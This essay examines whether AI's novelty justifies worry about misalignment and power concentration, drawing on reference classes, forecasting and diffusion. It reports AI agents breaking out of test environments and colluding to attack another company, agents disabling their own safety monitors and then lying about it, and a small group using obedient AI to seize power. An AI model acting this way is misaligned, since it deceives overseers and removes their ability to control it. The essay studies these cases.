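# Whether AI is new enough to justify concern about alignment and concentrated power

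## The claim that AI is new, and what depends on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which takes thought when people do it, such as translating a letter, writing a program or planning a journey. Some scientists have warned since the middle of the twentieth century that such software could escape its makers' control. Others fear that it will stay obedient, but to so few people that everyone else ends up in their power. Sceptics reply that societies have absorbed the printing press, electricity and the internet, and that AI is another technology of the same kind. The usual answer to them is the novelty premise, which holds that AI has, or will have, capabilities so unlike those of earlier technologies that past experience does not show it to be safe.

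### Two concerns

The fear of losing control of AI now has a real example. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with software tools. METR's outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), traced a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected a few unconnected breakouts. Instead, Cotra (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the team found that 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had formed large teams to cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims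 its developers or users intend. By that definition, these agents were misaligned, whatever was going on inside them.

The other concern, still hypothetical, is concentration of power, in which a small group gains lasting control over others without effective checks. Suppose a president and a dozen allies decide to cancel an election. Today they need soldiers to clear the streets, clerks to keep paying the soldiers and engineers to keep the electricity running, and if enough of these people refuse, the attempt fails. If AI systems could do most of that work and obeyed only this group, hardly anyone's refusal would matter.

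No machine disobeys anybody in that story. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on how a small group could use AI to seize power, notes with some irony that if an AI took over a country on someone's orders and then handed it to that person, alignment would seem to be working. The same commenter thinks the dangers of misalignment and concentrated power would probably arrive together, because plotters who rely on AI to seize power have to trust it and cannot easily use people to keep it in check.

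### The argument they share

Both concerns usually rest on the same short argument, in which N stands for whatever capability is supposed to be new.

1. AI has, or will have, capability N.
2. The safeguards that contained earlier technologies and agents work only where N is absent.
3. So the past record does not show that AI is safe.

A safeguard here is anything that kept an earlier technology, agent or institution within bounds, such as law, rivalry, slow spread or the need for human cooperation. In the story of the cancelled election, N is the ability to do the work of soldiers and clerks, and the safeguard is that rulers need those people to cooperate. If the fear is losing control of AI, N might be the ability to outwit a supervisor.

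The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A new drug with an unfamiliar chemistry gets no credit from the good safety record of aspirin, but nobody would infer from this that the drug is poisonous. The same holds for AI, and a little probability makes it exact:

odds that AI is safe, given the record = odds before looking at the record × (chance of such a record if AI is safe ÷ chance of such a record if AI is dangerous)

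Suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks the good record of past technologies four times likelier if AI is safe than if it is dangerous. The record then lifts their confidence in safety to 80%. Now let them accept the claim about safeguards. The old technologies would have behaved well in either case, because they lacked N, so the ratio drops from four to one and confidence falls back to 50%. It does not fall further. (The figures are invented; someone who began at 95% would go back to 95%.)

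The argument also depends heavily on the word "only" in the claim about safeguards. If N merely weakens the old safeguards, the ratio might settle at two, and the record would still provide some evidence. There are usually several safeguards. An AI system that could fool its supervisors might still depend on chips, electricity and money that other people control, so showing that supervision would fail doesn't show that the other safeguards would fail too.

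Even if the history of earlier technologies offers no reassurance about AI, it takes further premises to show that AI is dangerous. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the premises commonly used by people worried about extinction ("existential risk", or x-risk). They are that AI systems more capable than any human would probably be goal-directed, that their goals would probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and that such systems could take control of the future. The paper then raises objections to each premise. For example, a system might be very useful at pursuing an objective without searching for every conceivable means to it, and AI that learns its values from human examples might come close enough to human values. Someone could accept all of these objections and still agree that the history of electricity is no guide to superhuman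 machines.

Small groups have ruled without consent for much of recorded history, so the fear of concentrated power depends less on AI being new than the fear of losing control of AI does. But the claim that AI could make such rule much harder to end does depend on AI being new.

In *But AI is Different*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AgentMa (2026) doubts that people who invoke AI's novelty give the full argument they need. The post calls the premise "load-bearing" and gives examples of its use. In one, sceptics say that people have kept coerced populations under control for millennia, so they can control AI. The standard reply is that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be more capable and more alien. Of the three steps, this reply supplies only N.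 It doesn't explain which of the old instruments of control (guards, informers, the withholding of food) would fail against a more capable and more alien captive, or why. The explanation is sometimes easy, as with withholding food, which would fail because software does not eat, but the argument still has to include it.

### What "new" can mean

People who call AI new mean different things. Some mean that it differs in degree, doing more of what earlier machines did. Others mean that it differs in kind, so that it can't be placed on the same scale as its predecessors. Still others mean that it combines old properties for the first time, or that it has arrived unusually fast. A technology can also be new relative to a particular safeguard if it gets past one that stopped earlier technologies, even if it is ordinary in other respects. Three inventions show how a technology can be new in some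 of these senses but not in others.

| Sense of "new" | Printing press (1450s) | Nuclear weapons (1945) | Internet (1990s–2000s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater in degree | Yes: copies became far cheaper | Yes: one bomber did what had taken hundreds | Yes: messages became almost free |
| Different in kind | Hardly: scribes already copied books | Yes: the energy comes from the atomic nucleus | Doubtful: the telegraph already sent words across oceans |
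| New combination | Yes: metal type, paper and the screw press | Partly: a new explosive on existing aircraft | Yes: computers and telephone lines |
| Faster arrival | No: it took decades to spread | Yes: under seven years from the discovery of fission | Yes, compared with print |
| New relative to a safeguard | Yes: control over copyists | Yes: air defence by attrition | Yes: editors and publishers as gatekeepers |

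Every invention in the table was greater in degree than what came before, so a difference of degree alone cannot distinguish a dangerous technology from a safe one. Print illustrates the table's entries on safeguards. Before print, a bishop who wanted to suppress a book had a limited number of handwritten copies to find and few copyists to watch. Presses multiplied both the copies and the people making them, and the authorities responded by licensing printers and listing forbidden books.

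Air defence used to work by wearing the attacker down. If the defender shot down one bomber in ten on each raid, only about a third of the force was left after ten raids. That approach fails once each bomber carries an atomic bomb, because nine in ten get through on the first raid. Makrehchi (2025) recounts in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that deterrence and treaties then took over much of the role of air defence, while the need for rare materials and complex infrastructure still made a bomb hard to build. The internet let anyone reach a mass audience without an editor's permission, though Makrehchi says that economics, law and the limits of human attention still constrained it.

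Because the three-step argument is about safeguards, newness relative to a safeguard matters most here. The laser differed in kind from every earlier lamp, yet governments could contain it without reordering society. MP3 compression only shrank music files to about a tenth of their size, but it made record companies lose control of copying. Showing that AI is astonishing therefore does not, by itself, support premise 2.

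The three cases give the sceptic some support, because each invention defeated a safeguard and people then built another or fell back on one that still worked. Makrehchi concludes that the past contains no true singularity, meaning a break after which familiar laws and tools of government stop working, but only rapid shifts that institutions eventually absorbed. That is a fair reading of the three cases, but the repairs relied on people keeping the time and the authority to make new rules. Parliaments could license the printing press, for example, and nothing about the press could prevent them. Both concerns about AI are that this capacity for repair might be lost, either because AI systems might resist correction or because a small group might use them to put itself beyond correction. The novelty premise therefore has to establish much more than the failure of some existing rule. Makrehchi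 does not treat the historical pattern as a guarantee either, and expects AI to be governable in its typical effects but to carry a small chance of extreme ones.

He also proposes five tests for whether AI is breaking with the past. Three concern degree and speed: whether simple trends still predict the performance of AI models, whether AI improves itself without human oversight, and whether computing power, energy and data remain scarce. The other two concern safeguards: whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and whether law, schools and labour markets can adapt in time. A break on the first three tests would make problems with safeguards more likely, but could happen without them.

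### Present systems and expected ones

The premise covers what AI "has, or will have", and claims about the present need different evidence from claims about the future. Present systems can be observed directly. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) reported on a British safety evaluation in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases from October. One agent, instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app, treated this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the company's security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI does not yet know whether such models are overzealous in following instructions or have a particular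 tendency to evade monitoring. The difference matters because clearer instructions might cure overzealousness but would do little against a tendency to evade.

Isolation was the safeguard that failed in July, and it has failed before. Prisoners in separate cells have tapped messages to each other through walls and pipes. The Hugging Face attack was new in its scale, with hundreds of participants in a matter of days. Outer safeguards did hold, at least to the extent that humans discovered the attack and outside investigators had published their account of it by the end of August. Cotra nevertheless calls it a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

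Nobody can inspect a superintelligence in this way. Claims about expected systems rest on trends and on reasoning about what greater ability would bring, which makes it easy for both sides to confuse present systems with future ones. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* offered the reassurance that AI models do nothing unless humans tell them to, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" of agents close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That reassurance could only describe the systems of its time, and twelve months later 700 agents were doing something that nobody at OpenAI had asked for. The article did allow for systems that follow an instruction but miss its point, such as a racing-game agent that went round in circles collecting points and never tried to win. The opposite error is to cite powers that a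 superintelligence would have by definition as evidence that today's agents cannot be contained.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the normal-technology view, which holds that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that its effects will unfold over decades, as electricity's did. They separate claims about the present from claims about the future more carefully than most. They present the view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it, so a reader may accept the description but doubt the prediction.

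History is also a better guide to some predictions than to others. In a reply to AgentMa, a reader, Vivek S, grants that earlier technologies are a pretty good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But he thinks they are a poor guide to whether AI will come to do all the mental work that humans do. Electricity and television did not, but there was never a clear mechanism by which they could have, and for AI there is. This seems right as far as it goes. A past case counts as evidence in proportion to what it shares with the present one, and much of the dispute over forecasts is about which cases are comparable, known as the reference class.

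### The properties in question

When people try to say what N is, they usually name one or more of these properties.

- Generality: one system can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a blood test, where earlier machines mostly did one job each.
- Autonomous action: an agent carries out a long task without a person approving each step.
- Copying: once a developer has trained a model, running another copy takes only computing power, while every new human expert needs years of training.
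- Speed: AI systems can read, write and act faster than a person can follow.
- Learned behaviour: developers train a system on examples and rewards instead of writing rules for each case, so they cannot read off from its code what it will do.
- Replacement of human labour: AI might do the work of people whose cooperation firms, armies and governments now have to win.
- AI that improves AI: systems could speed up the research that produces better systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

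Most of these properties have precedents individually. Human employees can do many kinds of work, act on their own initiative and learn their behaviour, and corporations combine the talents of thousands of them. Computer viruses copy themselves. Trading programs have long acted faster than the people overseeing them, and markets added new circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, following the familiar pattern of repair after failure. People have also used computers to design better computers for decades, though people directed the work. The more defensible claim is that no earlier thing had all of these properties together. A computer virus can make ten thousand copies of itself overnight, which a malicious employee cannot do, but it cannot think of a new plan when the old one fails, as an employee could.

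Still, a combination of features matters to the argument only if it defeats existing safeguards. Copying and the replacement of labour are central to the fear of concentrated power because they could reduce the need for human cooperation. Learned behaviour and speed could make AI harder to supervise. Generality may weaken the protection of slow adoption, since developers no longer have to build a separate machine for every trade, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that this holds for work where errors have serious consequences. They describe progress in AI methods as a ladder, with each rung reducing the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. Self-driving cars still took over two decades, because developers could expand real-world trials only as fast as safety allowed.

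### From Good to the present camps

The idea that machines could think better than people is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 passage that opens Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Alan Turing wrote that humans should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep such machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments.

The mathematician I. J. Good turned the worry into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention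 people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to design a better one doesn't determine how much better the next will be or how long the series will continue. If the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable, that successor designs one 5% more capable, and the gain keeps halving, no machine in the series will ever be 22% more capable than the first. Good's argument also has to assume that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. He expected the machine too early as well. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes him as judging it "more probable than not" that somebody would build it within the twentieth century.

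Good anticipated both of the present concerns, alignment and concentrated power. His proviso about docility states the alignment problem, and Good (1962) had already proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, for fear that several would come into conflict. The abstract of the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thus argued from the premise that nothing like the machine had ever existed to the conclusion that it should be built quickly, which few of his successors accept.

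The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). His best-known example is a machine with the goal of making paper clips, which takes resources from everything else and fights the people who try to stop it, because being stopped would mean fewer paper clips. Most people who now put alignment first build on this line of thought, and many have replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, uses the history of computer chess to suggest how the normal-technology view may age. It also argues that some of that view's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will.

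Other camps don't fit neatly on either side of that dispute. Brookings treats the alignment problem as real, but in 2025 it judged general intelligence remote enough for policymakers to spend most of their effort elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention, but objects that longtermism and effective altruism, the movements that made them prominent, are weak on AI's social and political effects and receive disproportionate resources. Someone could share that complaint about priorities whether they thought AI was very new or hardly new at all. Another group is concerned mainly with concentrated power. Its members can agree with Bostrom's successors about what AI may become able to do and still disagree about the remedy, since an AI system that reliably carries out its owner's wishes is what the dozen plotters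 would need.

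## Past forecasts, base rates and what could refute the claim

AgentMa's complaint about missing steps is part of a wider objection. According to the post, people who call AI different get the idea from thinking about what intelligence is, not from observing intelligent systems, and claims reached this way have produced poor forecasts. Worse, believers can explain away any evidence that might count against the idea.

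### A premise that cannot lose

AgentMa thinks that believers in superintelligence can defend their premise against any objection. If a sceptic points out that AI research still has to wait for chips and power stations, so AI cannot improve itself overnight, a believer can reply that superintelligence belongs to no reference class, which makes the history of research irrelevant, or that a clever enough system would find a way round the shortage. If the sceptic persists, the believer can always suggest another way the future system might differ, because nobody has described it closely enough to rule one out. AgentMa also blames these replies for the spread of opinion among well-informed people, some of whom put the risk at 1% and others at 50% on the same facts.

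The charge of dodging the evidence applies to some believers more than others. Someone who sets aside the record of past technologies but says which safeguard would fail, and why, is not dodging the evidence. The argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI could overcome any obstacle is much weaker. Greater intelligence helps at chess, but it can't beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and whether it could overcome a shortage of chips depends on facts about chips. Believers accused of inventing a new difference between AI and past technologies whenever a comparison goes against them could list the differences before the argument starts.

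AgentMa offers less evidence that past forecasts were poor. Its main example is a passage from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been reading a history of the Russian Revolution. The factions opposed to the tsar argued over whether Russia was unique and whether to speak of "the working class" or "the people", and none of them foresaw how much dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange would matter to economic development. Patel suspects that debates about AI may be similarly misguided. He may be right, but one case doesn't establish a pattern, and base rates did no better in this one. In January 1917 the Romanovs had ruled Russia for more than three hundred years, and anyone forecasting from that history would have failed to predict their fall that year.

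AgentMa also argues that since people with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, predictions about an unprecedented system should fare even worse. This runs together causes and outcomes. Economists cannot agree on how much the internet has added to national income, yet plenty of people in 1995 correctly expected it to spread. (If the argument did work, it would weaken forecasts of safety as well as forecasts of disaster.)

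In his comment on the post, Vivek S replies that for some questions we can only use conceptual reasoning. Nobody can look up how often powerful AI has disempowered humanity. He accepts that such reasoning easily goes wrong and recommends humility in both directions. That is sensible, but it doesn't answer the charge that no evidence could ever correct the reasoning.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) bring the same charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods give AI systems alien preferences, and that systems powerful enough to act on those preferences would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues call a theory of training "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what superintelligent systems will do and nothing about today's. They are hardly neutral,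 since they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they note that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present systems in their online appendix, which lists models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or declared themselves "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human behaviour and so fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. They have a point, but their theory is also hard to refute, because nearly any bad behaviour has a human precedent. The attack on Hugging Face shows the difficulty. Agents that form teams to cheat may have motives that nobody meant to give them, or they may be behaving like students who cheat together, and neither theory predicted which.

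The book's claim is hard to refute with evidence mainly because it divides time into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone, and in the second, it is strong enough that a single failure would be the last. People can test their solutions only in the first period but need them to work in the second. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They point out that nobody can switch off Microsoft, but Microsoft can't take over the world either, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix faults. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI's models became far more obedient.

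This reply can be tested against evidence. If developers learn from faults in moderately capable systems how to control stronger ones, control should improve, or at least hold steady, from one generation to the next. It did improve for several years. The breakout in July 2026 is evidence against the reply, but one incident does not establish a trend.

A commenter on the essay defends purely logical argument, saying that if a person can work out how a system might fake good behaviour during training, a more capable system could too, and it would be silly to demand an example first. This argument shows that the danger is possible. How likely it is depends on what training produces, which can't be determined by logic alone.

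### How the choice of comparison settles the answer

Sceptics tend to regard base rates as the sober alternative. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied a rule for estimating the chance of an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials, for someone who starts with no idea how common it is:

chance next time = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule in effect adds two imaginary trials, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not, so an event that has not yet occurred still gets a probability above zero.

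Applying Laplace's rule to AI requires a list of comparable technologies. *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 history of long-term growth by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, contains a well-known list of 24 general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies with effects across a whole economy, over about 10,000 years. The list includes writing, bronze, printing, electricity and the computer. None has wiped out humanity or placed it permanently under anyone's control, so by Laplace's rule the chance that the next one will do either is 1/26, or about 4%.

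That figure is less certain than it looks. If one such technology in ten were fatal, the first 24 would still all turn out harmless about 8% of the time, and in the other cases nobody would be left to compile the list. The estimate also depends on how many imaginary trials are added. Laplace's rule adds one for each outcome, and a common alternative adds half a trial instead, which cuts the estimate to 2%.

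The number 24 is a judgement. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, define these technologies by their technical characteristics and accept that marginal cases may remain uncertain. Their earlier list leaves out nuclear weapons, which could have ended the world, but includes lean production (running factories with little waste or spare stock), which could hardly have done so. Extending the list to 98 harmless inventions would lower the estimate to 1% without adding any evidence about AI.

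The estimate also depends on whose catastrophe counts. The three-masted sailing ship is on the list and did not destroy humanity, but it carried the Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs. Such ships brought together groups of very unequal capability, and someone who sees AI as an arriving power rather than a new kind of machine will want to know how those meetings ended. Suppose this person picks ten of them and finds that the weaker side lost control of its land in eight (these numbers are invented). Laplace's rule then gives a 9/12, or 75%, chance that the weaker side loses control in the next such meeting.

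The 75% figure is no more trustworthy than the 4% one. People remember conquests better than centuries of uneventful trade, so the ten cases are probably not typical. Disease did much of the killing in the Americas. The conquerors wanted land and labour, which AI systems might have no use for. Humans also design AI systems and supply their electricity, whereas the Aztecs had no such control over the Spaniards. The estimate rose from 4% to 75% without any new evidence about AI, because AI was treated as more like a rival than a tool. The base rate was supposed to help decide which of the two it resembles.

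Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did the same with many more classes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and he considered a superhuman version. These are some of his results for the first fifty years after such a system appears. The averages are weighted by how informative he thought each comparison was.

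| Class | What he estimated | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everybody | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

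Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the reference classes. His estimates of how far AGI would come to control the resources that people control now were much higher, between 5% and 60%. Humans, after all, have taken over a far larger share of the land than the share of species they have exterminated.

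He acknowledges the complaint that this ends in "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering its favourite comparison. He answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person has to rely on. Someone who is very worried about AI, for example, is probably relying on what humans did to other animals. Showing this seems the best use of the method. It won't produce a number that a sceptic must accept, but it can shift the dispute from numbers to how closely AI resembles each case, which people can give reasons about.

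### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI catastrophe has any useful reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to somebody who doubts it. A car insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can use physics and the record of smaller asteroids to calculate how often large ones strike. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no similar cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters can rely only on their own judgement.

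Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a good track record would not make that judgement trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first reports it exactly, while the second never gives a figure below 1% and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars and still be very wrong about extinction.

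Existing estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament that AI as Normal Technology considers the most careful exercise of its kind, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have a proven record on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants argued for months and were offered money for changing each other's minds, but few changed their own.

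A sceptic who objects that AI catastrophe has no reference class cannot also cite the 24 harmless technologies as evidence that it won't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call extinction from AI an event like no other, which is itself a novelty claim. They can consistently combine this with the view that AI will spread as electricity did, because there are many past cases of technologies spreading and none of human extinction.

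In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also separate "speculative" risks from the rest. They call a risk speculative when nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero and research might find out. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty lay in the measurements, since the asteroid was either on course or not, and further observation settled which. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense. If an analyst puts its risk over the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty lies mostly in how events will unfold, and more observation will not remove it. Catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

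AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from a group of forecasters who expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. They say the nuclear example undermines the distinction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and in another dispute two teams of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put the chance of either nuclear war or AI catastrophe at 0% or 100%, but everyone else has to start from a doubtful base rate and adjust it. The group admits that this is harder for AI, but considers the difference one of degree. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the risk that AI will erode social trust, though they have no precise model of it.

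The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about the distinction, and the asteroid YR4 supports it. YR4 was a speculative risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, yet astronomers had a good estimate of the risk and an excellent reason to keep watching. Whether more research could show a risk to be zero doesn't determine how big the risk looks now or how much attention it deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about justification still holds. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they cannot reasonably reject, and "some forecasters said 10%" is a poor reason.

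### Growthers, base-raters and false alarms

The AI Futures Project worries that calling a risk speculative becomes an excuse for ignoring it, and compares AI with the early days of COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new virus. "Growthers" looked at how fast cases were multiplying and expected a global disaster. "Base-raters" also knew about the growth curves, but thought that very bad outcomes are rare and that the world seldom changes quickly, even if they couldn't explain what would stop the virus. Cowen said he was increasingly concerned but did not know which school was wiser, and within weeks the growthers were proved right.

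But this alarm was chosen because it turned out to be right. The AI Futures Project itself brings up the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, when some people feared that gas from the comet's tail would poison the Earth. It does not think the example weakens its argument, because the project asks only that people use the best tools they have for deciding under uncertainty and stop treating great uncertainty as proof of safety.

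Other epidemics are a harder test. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. In September 2014 American health officials extrapolated the growth in Ebola cases and projected up to 1.4 million in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic came to fewer than 30,000 cases, so the projection was too high by a factor of almost fifty. But things did change, partly because of warnings like this one, so it is hard to say which alarms were false.

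COVID-19 in 2020 differed from Ebola in 2014 in how it spread, and people could check this. Ebola patients pass on the disease mainly once they are visibly ill, so isolating the sick works. People with COVID-19 could infect others before they had symptoms, and by early March the virus was in dozens of countries. People who relied on base rates also compared the virus with the wrong outbreaks, when they could have used the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. The AI Futures Project can fairly reply that few people saw it that way at the time. Even so, COVID-19 was a dangerous case of something familiar, so it lends little support to the claim that something without precedent will be dangerous.

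It does support acting before one is certain. A precaution that would prevent a disaster is worth taking if

probability of the disaster × loss avoided > cost of the precaution

If the loss is 100 and a law requiring companies to report AI incidents costs 1, the law is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Both the 4% from general-purpose technologies and the 75% from unequal encounters meet that threshold. A halt to AI development that costs 30 is worthwhile only at the 75% figure. These calculations assume that each measure works perfectly, which overstates their benefits. The choice of reference class therefore matters most for expensive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor already favour incident reporting, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, but oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few developers.

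### What would count as evidence

The novelty premise can be tested even if no single observation would refute it. The test requires an observation that is more probable if the premise is true than if it is false, and that people can make early enough to be useful. If seeing something would raise a person's confidence in the premise, looking for it properly and not finding it must lower that confidence. Someone who took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that AI agents can escape familiar kinds of supervision should treat every year without such an attack, under similar conditions, as a sign that they can't.

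By this standard, even the suspicion that AI systems only pretend to be friendly can be tested, though with difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behavior proves little because developers trained the models to display it. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence.

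Suppose a system that only pretends to be aligned would slip once in a hundred conversations, and a sincere one never would. The pretender would have about one chance in 23,000 of getting through a thousand independent conversations without a slip, so a clean record would all but rule it out. But real conversations are not independent, and a pretender waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would behave well until one came. The informative tests are therefore the ones that appear to offer such an opportunity.

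Evidence may be able to narrow the dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They paired optimists about existential risk with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two settled everything else. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and a different method of sorting might have given different shares. Still, the result suggests that AgentMa is right that people can share the facts and disagree about the danger, but too pessimistic about what follows, because researchers can investigate causes and eventually check forecasts.

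One of the pairs shows why the reference class matters. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argued that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, argued that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. According to Koçak and colleagues, one root disagreement is whether the historical pattern applies to failures from which nobody can recover. A survey of past countermeasures can't settle that, because it would only include cases where people recovered. Observations of AI itself may be more useful, provided both sides agree beforehand on a date and a threshold. Each of the following observations would be more likely if the novelty premise is true, although none would show by itself that AI is dangerous.

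- Diffusion: hospitals, courts and banks hand consequential decisions to AI within a few years of its becoming able to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they name the adoption rate of new applications as a key figure to watch. The count should be of decisions or working hours, because millions of occasional users would be compatible with either view.
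- Superhuman performance: AI clearly and repeatedly beats teams of trained people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will do neither. Years of near ties, while AI went on improving at other things, would favour them.
- AI-led research: AI systems choose the questions, run the experiments and judge the results, and progress speeds up even when the supply of computing power does not. AgentMa remarks that no company yet sacks its programmers to buy more chips. If AI took over the research and progress still rose only as fast as the supply of chips, the believer in rapid self-improvement would have lost a prediction.

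## Whether AI spreads like electricity and the internet

In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, largely regardless of how capable the software becomes. They reason that a new capability has little effect until somebody builds a product from it and other people rearrange their work around the product. If they are right, slow spread will remain a safeguard, giving societies time to find AI's faults and write rules for it.

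### Four stages and their speed limits

The essay describes four stages in a technology's development and spread. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation, in the essay's sense, turns a method into a product that a hospital or a shop can use. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider social process, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a laboratory breakthrough may not speed up the later stages.

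Inventors need computing power and money, and they tend to work on the same popular ideas. For decades, AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of nearly all current systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. None of this shows that invention in AI is slow, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods could improve at any speed.

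Product developers depend on feedback from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of better software and better data, but took two decades because a crash can kill somebody. Even where mistakes do little harm, much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

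A failed medical product shows why caution slows this stage. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. That input gave away the answer in old records, but it is no help in warning doctors before they suspect anything. A simple formula using the same input would have failed too, though someone checking a short list of inputs might have spotted the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about fifty uses of software to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still used decades-old statistical methods.

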